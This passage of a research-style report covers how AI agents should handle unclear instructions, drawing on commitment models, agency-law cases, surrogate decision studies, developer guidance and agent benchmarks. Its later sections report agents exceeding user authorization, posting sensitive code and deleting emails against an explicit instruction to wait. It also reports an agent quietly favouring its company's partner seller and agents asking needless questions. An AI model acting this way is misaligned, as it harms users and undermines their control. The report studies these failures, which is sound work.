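The subtraction means that a tempting item can make the menu worse even if she does not order it.

| Menu | What she orders | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Salad and fish | Salad | 4 − 1 = 3 |
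| Salad and burger | Burger | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Adding fish to the menu makes it worse for a diner who has to resist it, and adding a burger makes it worse because she gives in. In Kreps's model, combining two menus produces one at least as good as the better of the two, but in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the combined menu is at best as good as the better menu and at worst as bad as the worse one.

People who misjudge how tempted they will be can also choose the wrong commitment. In another of Dean's examples, salad has a long-run utility of 5 and no temptation. The burger still has a long-run utility of 1. Its temptation is 9, but the dieter thinks it is only 5. She can sign a contract that fines her for eating the burger, and the fine lowers both the burger's long-run utility and its temptation by 2.

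She expects the contract to work because she thinks the burger's total will be −1 + 3 = 2, less than the salad's 5. But its real total is −1 + 7 = 6, so she eats the burger and pays the fine. Her long-run utility is −1, when it would have been 1 if she had eaten the burger without the contract, as she would have done. An agent that arranges a commitment for someone should therefore consider how likely that person is to keep it, especially if it penalizes an option instead of removing it.

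Someone may also want protection from temptation but need flexibility for unexpected events. Dean describes a model of saving by Amador, Angeletos and Werning, in which a person expects to overspend but does not know how much she will need. Under certain conditions, her best plan is to require herself to save a minimum amount and leave the rest available. An agent could similarly lock away part of someone's salary each month.

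These models do not show how common such preferences are. In Dean and McNeill's arithmetic experiment, just 6 per cent of people paid for a contract with fewer options. An agent should therefore hide the burger restaurants if its user asks it to, but not because it has decided that she lacks willpower. If she later asks to see them again, her two instructions conflict. The agent can avoid some of that trouble by asking at the start whether she wants it to refuse such requests, and for how long.

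### When someone delegates to avoid deciding

Some people use an agent because they don't want to make the decision themselves. Someone who says "just book somewhere decent" has already decided how much effort to spend on the hotel. If the agent replies with five hotels, she has to do the work she was trying to avoid.

She may also want to avoid responsibility for the choice. Iyengar and Lepper suggested that people feel more responsible for their choice when they have many options. In a later experiment, Scheibehenne and colleagues found that a larger selection put people off choosing when they knew they would have to justify their choice. They suggest that the best options in a large set are often similar, which makes it hard to explain why one is better. People in these experiments were choosing for themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence that people delegate to avoid responsibility.

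If Ana has to explain her hotel bill to her employer, the assistant can help by choosing a hotel and giving her a simple reason for the choice, such as "the cheapest one within walking distance of the meeting". If it gave her a list of similar hotels instead, she would have to find a reason herself.

But not everyone who avoids a choice wants somebody else to make it. A person may be putting it off, prefer things as they are, think the decision isn't worth the effort, or be waiting in case something better turns up. Researchers know little about which of these reasons led people in the overload experiments to choose nothing. An agent should therefore be slow to treat silence as permission to decide. It has that permission if the person says "you choose", but not if they say "let me think about it".

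When the decision has been left to the agent, it can often take the first option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. This suits someone who would be content with any of several hotels and wants the matter settled. The agent should still ask about anything that could make a hotel unsuitable, such as whether she needs a lift.

### When committing is more helpful

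An agent can include these burdens in the calculation it already uses. Let c be everything Ana loses by keeping the decision open, apart from the fee. It includes the effort of deciding later and any satisfaction she loses because her choice is not final. The changeable ticket is then worth 85 − c. A fixed ticket is still worth 100 − 80q, where q is the probability of the less likely day, so committing is better when

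c > 80q − 15

| Probability of the less likely day | Fixed ticket | Changeable ticket, before subtracting c | Commit if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 68 | 85 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 92 | 85 | Any value |

Suppose keeping the decision open is as much trouble for Ana as answering a message, which she would give up 10 to avoid. At the original probability of 0.40, the changeable ticket is still better by 7. At 0.25, the assistant should buy the fixed ticket, although it would have bought the changeable one if it had considered only the fee.

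The case for committing is stronger when the person will learn nothing useful by waiting, because she would then bear the burdens of keeping her options open for no gain. It is also stronger when a wrong choice would do little harm.

Some commitments make sense however sure or unsure Ana is about what she will want. If she asks the assistant to lock away her savings because she expects to be tempted to spend them, she may not want access to the money. The assistant should then check what she would need in an emergency and lock the savings away.

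## What rules apply to human and AI agents whose instructions are unclear?

An agent rarely knows exactly how much it is worth to ask a question or buy a changeable ticket. Human agents have long worked under general legal rules instead, and AI developers now write rules for their models. The law also has to determine who pays when an agent guesses wrong.

### An order with two meanings

The leading English case is *Ireland v. Livingston*, decided by the House of Lords in April 1872. A Liverpool merchant wrote to agents in Mauritius asking them to buy and ship 500 tons of sugar within a price limit. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents bought and shipped about 400 tons, and the merchant refused it.

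A lower court had sided with the merchant, but the House of Lords decided that the agents had carried out the order, because the merchant's letter could fairly mean more than one thing and they had acted in good faith on one of its reasonable meanings. Under this rule the principal bears the loss, which makes sense when he could have worded the instructions more clearly. Asking him would also have been slow, because a letter took weeks to travel from Mauritius to Liverpool.

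Courts do not accept every reading that suits the agent. In *Boden v French* (1851), an agent had to sell goods at a price that would bring in 15 shillings a ton in cash. He sold them for 15 shillings and sixpence with two months to pay, and the court accepted this as a fair reading. But in *Bertram v Godfray* (1830), an agent who had undertaken to sell stock when the price was "at 85 or over" had to sell as soon as it reached 85, and could not wait for a higher price.

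The setting can also fill gaps in an instruction. Nineteenth-century English courts held that a servant selling his master's horse at a fair could guarantee its quality to the buyer, but a servant selling one privately could not if his master was not in the horse trade. Courts read formal powers of attorney more narrowly than everyday instructions. For example, a power to sell and transfer securities did not allow the agent to pledge them for a loan.

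Courts abroad adopted the rule from *Ireland v Livingston*. *Kinnear v. Powell*, an 1893 New York case about a shipping contract, repeats it. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a New York manufacturer had told its Sydney agents that all contracts "shall be submitted for approval". This could mean that the agents could only pass on offers, or that they could make contracts that were binding unless the manufacturer objected.

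The judges held that a customer could rely on the second reading. They added that if the manufacturer knew of a contract and did not object within a reasonable time, a jury could conclude that it had agreed. An agent that keeps its principal informed may therefore be able to treat her silence as agreement, but only if she has received the message and had time to respond.

### When the agent can see the problem

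The English Court of Appeal later limited this protection in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a case about payment for a shipment. Lord Justice Robert Goff said that if an ambiguity is obvious from the document, it may well be right for an agent "to have his instructions clarified by his principal, if time permits". He mentioned modern communications as a reason to expect this. His cautious wording does not require an agent to ask about every doubt.

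The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Credit Agricole Indosuez v Banque Nationale de Paris* (2001) applied this limit to a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. Credit Agricole had issued the letter, and Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP) had added its own promise to pay. The letter called for payment "180 days from the date of negotiation by deferred payment", which mixed up two different arrangements:

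- Under a negotiation credit, a bank can buy the seller's documents immediately, and the issuing bank must repay it later even if the seller turns out to be a fraud.
- Under a deferred payment credit, the seller has to wait for the money, and a bank that pays early does so at its own risk.

BNP paid the seller US$1,333,466.64 on the day it told Credit Agricole that it had passed on the letter. Two months later, Credit Agricole discovered that the seller had conspired with the buyer to defraud banks, and refused to repay BNP.

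A lower court had read the letter as a negotiation credit, but the Singapore Court of Appeal read it as a deferred payment credit. BNP argued that it should still get its money back because it had acted on a reasonable reading. The judges replied that the ambiguity was so obvious that any reasonable banker would have asked about it. They noted that the bank in the English case had told the issuing bank what it planned to do, and paid only after the issuing bank replied without objecting.

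Delaying the payment by a day to ask a question would have cost about $220 at 6 per cent interest. Asking was justified if it had even a one in 6,000 chance of preventing the loss.

The judges' remarks about asking were not essential to the result. They thought BNP had probably known what kind of credit it was, and that BNP was acting as Credit Agricole's agent only to add its promise. But under their reasoning, an agent may be at fault for relying on its reading without asking, even if that reading is good enough to persuade a judge, as BNP's did at first.

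### What a reasonable agent understands

In American law, an agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. Under section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency*, an agent may do what the principal has asked for or implied, and whatever is necessary to achieve the principal's aims. The test is what the agent reasonably understood when deciding how to act, so a choice does not become unauthorised because it later turns out badly.

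If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning applies, even if the words could be read another way. If the agent does not know, the instruction is read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would read it, given the circumstances and the agent's duty of loyalty. Under the first rule, the sugar agents would have had a much weaker case if they had known that the merchant wanted a full cargo.

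Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone who tells an agent to spend up to $100 to send a document overnight so that it arrives by 10 a.m. One service charges $95 and another $75. The agent may choose the $95 service if there have been problems with the cheaper one, because the instruction leaves room for that judgement. An agent who spent $150 would probably have to pay the extra $50.

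Circumstances can make this kind of judgement difficult. Someone who orders groceries probably wants the best price, but also wants the groceries. Riedl and Desai mention an AI agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. During a shortage caused by bird flu, an agent would have to decide how much more its user would pay for eggs before preferring to go without them.

### When the principal cannot answer

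A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia may be unable to say which treatment she wants. A relative or someone she chose earlier may then have to decide for her. Doctors and ethicists call this person a proxy or surrogate and often ask them to choose what the patient would have chosen.

*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and their proxies tried to predict the answers. The proxies were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

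If 68 per cent of patients wanted a treatment, someone who predicted "yes" for everybody would match that figure without knowing any of them. In 2007 the same researchers suggested predicting a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want, and early evidence indicated that this would be at least as accurate as asking a proxy. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues proposed making the prediction with a language model trained on the patient's own writing and records.

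Even a perfect record of what someone wanted can go out of date. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed research on end-of-life preferences in 2014, and most of the studies found that over 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same over time. That still leaves a substantial minority of people whose earlier answer would mislead a proxy. The accuracy studies also have to rely on imaginary situations, because researchers cannot ask patients who are unable to answer.

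Patients also differ in how closely they want others to follow their instructions. In 1992 Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how much freedom their doctor and proxy should have to override their stated wishes if that seemed best for the patient. Thirty-nine per cent wanted to allow no freedom, and 31 per cent complete freedom. A proxy may therefore know which treatment a patient prefers without knowing whether the patient wants that preference to be binding. People can answer this question in advance, and an agent could ask it before its principal becomes hard to reach.

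Deciding for someone else can be distressing too. David Wendler and Annette Rid reviewed 40 studies in 2011 and found that at least a third of proxies suffered emotionally, often for months or years. Proxies often said it helped to know what the patient wanted.

### The less restrictive option

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 applies in England and Wales when a person cannot make a particular decision herself. Anyone who decides for her must act in her best interests, taking account of her past and present wishes, feelings and values. Under section 1(6), they must also consider, before acting, whether an option that restricts her rights and freedom of action less would achieve the same purpose as effectively.

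Suppose a man with dementia sometimes leaves his house at night and gets lost. His family could lock the door, or they could fit a sensor that wakes a carer when he opens it. If the sensor would keep him just as safe, section 1(6) gives them a strong reason to prefer it. They can make this choice without knowing where he wants to go, much as an assistant can protect someone's empowerment without knowing her goal.

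Section 1(6) requires people to consider whether a less restrictive option would work equally well, which is narrower than a general rule to keep options open. If the sensor sometimes failed, the family would have to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of his freedom, and section 1(6) doesn't set that level. Under the Act's official code of practice, a more restrictive option may sometimes be in the person's best interests.

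The less restrictive option is also not always the easier one to undo. A locked door restricts a man even if his family can unlock it at any time. An operation to save someone's sight may be permanent and still leave her with much more freedom than she would have without it.

The Act also requires people to take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating her as unable to do so. Someone deciding for her must consider whether she is likely to become able to make the decision, and when. If a patient will wake from sedation tomorrow, a surgeon can carry out treatment that is urgent today and leave an optional operation for her to decide about.

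### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's main guidance is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, says that instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but that more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. This resembles the Restatement's approach, in which an agent considers both the principal's words and aims.

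The 2025 editions of the Model Spec state that when a request is unclear, a model should weigh the burden of a clarifying question against the harm that a wrong assumption could do. That harm depends on how long the task will take, whether the user will have a chance to correct the mistake, and whether the action has real-world effects. In a long task, the model can keep working on other parts while it waits for an answer.

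Those editions also cover side effects that the user may not have intended. The model should pause if it is unsure whether the user would accept one and a mistake would be worse than the interruption. It should warn the user about harmful effects and try to make its actions easy to reverse, for example by backing up a file before changing it.

In January 2026, Anthropic published guidance for Claude that it calls a constitution. Under it, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time in a long task, Claude should also look for ways to keep working, such as sending a question and continuing with something else, or making a choice that is clear to the user and easy to reverse.

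According to the constitution, the moment just before a destructive action is usually when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. An agent told to tidy a folder could therefore sort the files into groups without asking, but check with the user before deleting any.

Neither company gives a formula for these comparisons, so two models could follow the same guidance and still differ in how often they ask. A model's behavior also depends on its training.

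### Questions and mistakes that cannot be undone

The legal rules and the developers' guidance all take some account of how hard it is to ask, but they treat irreversible actions differently:

| Rules | Difficulty of asking | Whether the action can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law | An agent who sees an obvious ambiguity should usually ask if there is time | Has no separate test, but may affect what is reasonable |
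| Mental Capacity Act | People must take practicable steps to help the person decide | Matters mainly through her interests and freedom of action |
| OpenAI's 2025 guidance | The model compares the burden of asking with the harm of a wrong assumption | An uncorrectable mistake strengthens the case for asking |
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude should avoid long waits where it reasonably can | Claude should take special care before destructive actions |

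Suppose someone asks an agent to book "the Station Hotel", and the town has two hotels with that name. The ambiguity is obvious and the agent has time to ask, so Goff's remarks suggest that it should. Under the developers' guidance, it could instead book a room with free cancellation and tell the person which hotel it chose. If the room were non-refundable, both approaches would favour asking.

The difference may come partly from the kinds of cases that reach a court. People have little reason to sue over a booking that the agent cancelled for free, so judges mostly see mistakes that could not be undone. Developers also have to write rules for harmless cases, which are probably much more common.

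### Where the comparison with human agents fails

Riedl and Desai point out that the law disciplines human agents partly through financial penalties, which software does not face. An AI agent that overspends by $50 on a delivery cannot pay it back, because it has no money of its own. Human agents also agree to work under the principal's control, while developers have to build that control into software.

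This changes the effect of *Ireland v Livingston*. The rule divided losses between a principal and an agent who could both pay. If a court applied it directly to an AI agent, a reasonable misreading would leave the loss with the user, and the company that supplied the agent might pay nothing. Goff's limit would then matter a great deal, because software can usually send a question within seconds. But the user still has to answer, so a company should not be able to escape responsibility by making its agent ask about everything.

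Loyalty is another difficulty. A human agent has a legal duty to act for the principal's benefit, which helps fill gaps in instructions. Riedl and Desai describe an AI agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds one seller offering it for $425 and another for $450, and buys from the second because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the limit, and the user may never learn of the lower price.

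Unclear instructions make it easier for an agent to hide that it favors its company's interests. If someone asks for "a decent hotel", many choices would be reasonable, and an agent could always pick one that pays its company a commission. A single booking would give the user little reason to suspect anything. An investigator could send an AI agent many similar requests and check how often it picks the company's partners, which would be much harder to do with a human travel agent.

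The law may already cover cases where an AI agent misleads someone other than the person it acts for. A chatbot on Air Canada's website promised a customer a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The airline had to bear the loss, and holding it responsible did not require treating the chatbot as a person.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to software. They use the law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to prevent them. One is to limit what an agent can do through the interfaces that connect it to shops and other services. Another is to have the agent explain its actions, so that users can stop a mistake beforehand or reverse it afterwards.

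These measures could replace some of the penalties that restrain human agents. A $100 spending limit would block the $150 delivery. But a limit cannot clarify an unclear instruction. If both Station Hotels cost $90 a night, the agent can book the wrong one without exceeding any limit, and an explanation will help only if the user reads it in time.

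## How well do current AI agents decide when to ask, and how can this be tested?

Developers tell models to weigh the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake, but models may not do this. To check, researchers leave something out of a request, work out the best response and compare it with what the agent does. Results vary widely between tests. Some agents fail to ask for facts they need, while others ask when they already have enough information to act.

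### Planning with facts missing

Ask2Decide, the planning test in *From Questions to Decisions*, has 43 tasks, such as routing deliveries, rostering nurses or blending sweets. An "operator", either a person or a language model, knows the facts missing from the request and records the agent is given. In one task the agent has to plan door-to-door rides for two vehicles, and only the operator knows that the first vehicle must be back at the depot by 10:00. The operator answers only questions about a specific item, such as one vehicle or one customer, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?"

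The optimisation software that values each fact gives a loss of 1 to any plan that nobody could carry out. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that does not know whether a fact is true can still pick the plan that does least badly in the worse of the two cases. The loss it risks even then is the fact's regret:

Regret = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is true, loss if it is not)

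If the same plan is best either way, the regret is 0. In the sweets task, the records contain out-of-date ingredient prices. Learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so an agent loses nothing by not asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and the regret is 0.093.

Many of the facts that matter have a "twin", a fact of the same kind that makes no difference. For example, the first vehicle's 10:00 deadline changes the best plan, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline does not. An agent that asks about everything will learn both kinds equally often, while one that thinks about its plan should learn the facts that matter more often than their twins.

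Four models took the test with a simulated operator. When they received every fact at the start, between 5 and 28 per cent of their first plans were infeasible, meaning that nobody could have carried them out. When they had to ask for the facts, the figure was 58 to 98 per cent:

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Final plan infeasible | Facts that mattered, learned before the first plan | Twins learned before the first plan |
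|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

The three models that regularly asked questions learned only slightly more of the facts that mattered than of the twins. This difference disappeared on the 17 large tasks for which the software could find the best plan. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on these tasks, and learned 37 per cent of the facts that mattered and 39 per cent of the twins. It was not working out which answers could change its plan.

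The share of infeasible plans is probably a poor guide to how often such agents would fail at work, because a real dispatcher asked "anything unusual today?" might well mention the 10:00 deadline. The comparison with twins is more reliable, because the operator's rule made both kinds of fact equally hard to obtain. The test also didn't include the most capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

If the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. These revisions helped even GLM-5.3 Flash, which had asked almost nothing. Proposing a plan and accepting corrections can therefore make up for poor questioning, but only if someone checks the plan before anyone carries it out.

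### Real and simulated users

Most tests of this kind use a language model to play the user, because having people answer every agent many times would be expensive. To see how realistic this is, Ask2Decide had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner.

After a wrong plan, 43 per cent of people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated operator left out the fact in only 7 per cent of its replies to wrong plans. People's replies were also shorter, at about 24 characters compared with the simulator's 35, excluding spaces and punctuation.

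The researchers then built a simulator that copies these habits. It first picks a type of reaction, using the rates at which people accepted plans, rejected them, hinted or gave corrections. It then selects the relevant facts and writes a reply in the style of people's real replies. After a wrong plan, it left out the correcting fact 48 per cent of the time, much closer to what people did.

The share of final plans that were infeasible differed little between operators. On the 22 tasks that people took part in, it was 8 per cent with people and 6 per cent with the ordinary simulator. First plans were infeasible more often with the simulator (49 per cent) than with people (33 per cent). In a separate comparison on 24 tasks, the number of infeasible first plans rose from 14 to 16, and of infeasible final plans from 3 to 4, when the realistic simulator replaced the ordinary one. With one run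 per task, differences this small could be due to chance.

The people in the study also had an easier job than most real users, because they had the facts in front of them, could see whether each plan would work, and could get help finding the fact a question was about. Someone answering from memory during a meeting may forget a fact or get it wrong. A simulator that copies the study's participants will not reproduce those mistakes.

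Even a user who answers willingly may not have the information the agent needs. In one case from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different simulated users, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent should have checked which years were available before asking.

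### Recognising that no question is needed

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li and colleagues tested whether agents ask needless questions or fail to ask necessary ones. The tasks were to divide objects among people, schedule meetings, choose an apartment for a group, and pair the members of two groups according to their preferences. The agent could act, ask about someone's preference, ask which rule the group wanted to follow, or propose relaxing a requirement that made the request impossible.

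The tasks come in pairs. Both tasks in a pair pose the same kind of problem, but the agent needs to intervene in only one of them. Suppose four residents rank four apartments, and the rule is to avoid choosing an apartment that anyone ranks very low. The best apartment is the one whose worst ranking is highest. Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice.

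In one task, the agent does not know whether the first resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 3. Apartment 1 wins either way, so the agent should choose it without asking. In the paired task, it does not know whether she prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2. If she prefers apartment 2, apartment 1 is her last choice and apartment 2 wins, so the agent has to ask.

Sometimes asking about preferences would not help the agent choose. If the group wants to pay at most 7,000 in rent and commute at most 18 minutes, none of the four apartments qualifies. The agent should then propose raising the rent limit to 10,000 or the commuting limit to 52 minutes. Either change would make one apartment qualify.

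The first of three scores counts correct decisions about whether to act, ask or relax a requirement. The second counts pairs in which both decisions are correct, so an agent that intervened every time would score zero. The third and strictest also requires the agent to give a valid action, question or repair.

| Model | Correct decisions | Both decisions in a pair correct | Decision and content correct |
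|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.3% | 76.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | 32.5% |

The last column understates how well the models did. GPT-6 Astra correctly chose to relax a requirement in all 720 tasks that called for it, but all of those answers failed because they left out a field the checking program expected. When the researchers spelled out the format on half of the tasks, its score for decisions and content rose from 51 to 94 per cent.

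Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 mistakes about whether to intervene, and 468 of them came when it already had enough information to act. Most of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes were also of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened needlessly in 244 tasks and failed to intervene when it should have in 119.

Changing the instructions also reduced these mistakes. In one version, the researchers spelled out the format and had the models give evidence for their decisions, such as the best action under each possible preference. GPT-6 Astra then got both decisions right in 95 per cent of pairs, up from 86 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 89 per cent, up from 74 per cent. Many needless questions may therefore come from agents failing to check whether the answer would change what they do, and developers can tell them to check.

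Agents seemed too ready to ask in this test but missed many important facts in Ask2Decide. One likely reason is that the apartment task states which comparison is missing, while the records in Ask2Decide look complete and the agent has to suspect that they are not. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that the newest models checked for a second Sophia Silva only if the search results hinted that there was one. Models seem to respond more to how noticeable missing information is than to how important it is, although these tests used different models and tasks.

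The questions agents asked in *PersonaCUABench* also suggest that they judge poorly when to ask. Of 609 questions, only 24 per cent were about something the user had left out, while 53 per cent were about something the user had already stated and 23 per cent had nothing to do with the user's requirements. Users left out more when they wanted information than when they wanted the agent to do something, yet only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5 per cent of the cases where users wanted information.

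### Incomplete requests for software

Coding agents can do serious damage when they guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 69 routine software operations jobs, such as deleting old files or undoing a faulty release. Each job had 32 versions that varied in how clearly the request described the action, how clearly it identified the target, and how far a mistake would spread.

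The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the request called for in 56 to 68 per cent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and the software running it. They changed the wrong thing mainly because the request described the target vaguely, for example as "the old one". Telling them that the action would affect a shared or live system barely made them less likely to act. It should have made them much more cautious if they were weighing the inconvenience of asking against the harm of a mistake.

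These rates come from requests that the researchers deliberately made vague, and the agents didn't need approval for each action. But the agents' insensitivity to consequences is worrying because the researchers changed only the wording and kept the rest of the job the same.

A more recent test, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures how well coding agents ask questions when they know they should. Its 100 tasks are based on jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, where each client had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client any number of questions, but only before it starts building. The software passes only if it meets every tested requirement.

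The researchers gave two of the models the same tasks under three conditions:

| Model | No questions | Questions before building | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking clearly helped, but it closed only 62 per cent of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52 per cent for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67 per cent of tasks after asking questions.

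Some of the remaining failures may come from agents misunderstanding the client's answers. After the questions, a separate copy of each agent took a quiz about what the client wanted. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement that was missing from the original request, between 3 and 6 per cent of the quiz answers were wrong. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding each of five requirements would get at least one wrong in nearly a quarter of projects.

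The test probably makes asking look easier than it is. A second model checked each of the client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it, but a real client's replies would not be checked this way. The instructions also told the agents to clarify important details, so the results do not show how often they would have asked without that instruction.

### How often agents stop to ask in everyday use

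Researchers choose how many vague requests to include in a test, so tests can't show how common such requests are in real use. Developers have better evidence, but few publish it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, the agent also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

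Vague requests were not the main reason it stopped:

| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

In the largest group, the agent works out the options and leaves the choice to the user, but these figures do not show whether the choices mattered. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Users most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Claude might have avoided some of those interruptions by asking first.

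People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking everything in advance to watching and stepping in, which works well only while the agent's mistakes can be undone.

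Most actions that AI agents take are probably reversible. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But agents take many actions, and at that rate one in every 125 would be irreversible. Claude itself classified the actions, often without seeing the rest of the task. The data come from one company in late 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

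### Acting without permission

An agent can also make a decision that belongs to the user without asking. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had allowed, and expands them into 286 tasks. In one, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a message containing sensitive code. It also finds the right fix, so a test that checked only the fix would count this as a success.

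Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. They exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. The same model's rate could vary with the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14 per cent of runs in two harnesses and 19 per cent in the third.

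The researchers built the tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so agents could overstep much less often in ordinary use. Their conclusion that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them is therefore too strong. The test may also miss some overstepping, because it looks only for specific actions the researchers listed in advance.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall to how often agents overstepped, which they did in 19.3 per cent of runs at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly found that extra reasoning did not make models better at asking. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs when they faced only ordinary pressures and 17.6 per cent when someone had planted malicious instructions.

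Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs and in 21.6 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues allowed for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This is only a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask and may have asked in runs where they were already being careful. The simulated user was always available and never changed its mind.

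An agent can act without approval even when it has been clearly told to wait. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post, reports that in February Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, it started deleting emails, apparently because her instruction had dropped out of the model's working memory. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

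The agent did not have to judge whether a question was worthwhile, because Yue had already told it to ask. It had behaved well for weeks, but on an inbox too small to reveal the problem. Most tests have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are fairly short, and an agent that defers correctly in a five-minute task may not do so after hours of work.

### What the tests leave out

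Most of these tests don't penalise the agent for asking questions. Ask2Decide limits the operator to 15 messages but has no penalty for using all of them, and *SWE-Clar* sets no limit. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) deducts a fixed amount for each question, as do the guessing games that Dong and colleagues used. But the deduction is the same whether the agent messages Ana at lunch or in the middle of a negotiation.

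Most tests also assume that the user already knows the answer. In the Upwork jobs, an average of 69 per cent of the requirements missing from the client's original request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. Some clients may have made up their minds only as the work went on. The researchers used each client's final requirements from the start, so the simulated client is never undecided.

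*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that tests of how well models adapt to individual users don't record how reliable a preference is separately from what it is. The tests therefore can't distinguish an agent that has forgotten what a user likes from one that remembers but relies on an outdated preference. *AcCoRD* is a partial exception to the usual assumption that users already have preferences, because some of its simulated users form one only when they see what is available.

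None of these tests lets an agent pay for flexibility. In Ask2Decide, an agent can choose a cautious plan that works whether or not a fact is true, but it can't pay to keep a spare vehicle ready and decide later. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, it can't put deposits on two apartments while a resident decides. An agent could therefore get a perfect score even if it would never consider buying a changeable ticket.

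### A test based on Ana's ticket

The ticket example can illustrate how a test might fill these gaps. A note gives the agent the usual probabilities, 0.6 for Friday and 0.4 for Saturday. It can buy a fixed ticket, buy a changeable one, ask Ana or wait, which still costs 25. The test varies four things:

- Ana either chose her day last week or will not know it until her negotiation ends.
- A question costs her 10 or 20.
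- The changeable ticket costs an extra 15 or 40.
- Flying on the wrong day costs her 80 or 10.

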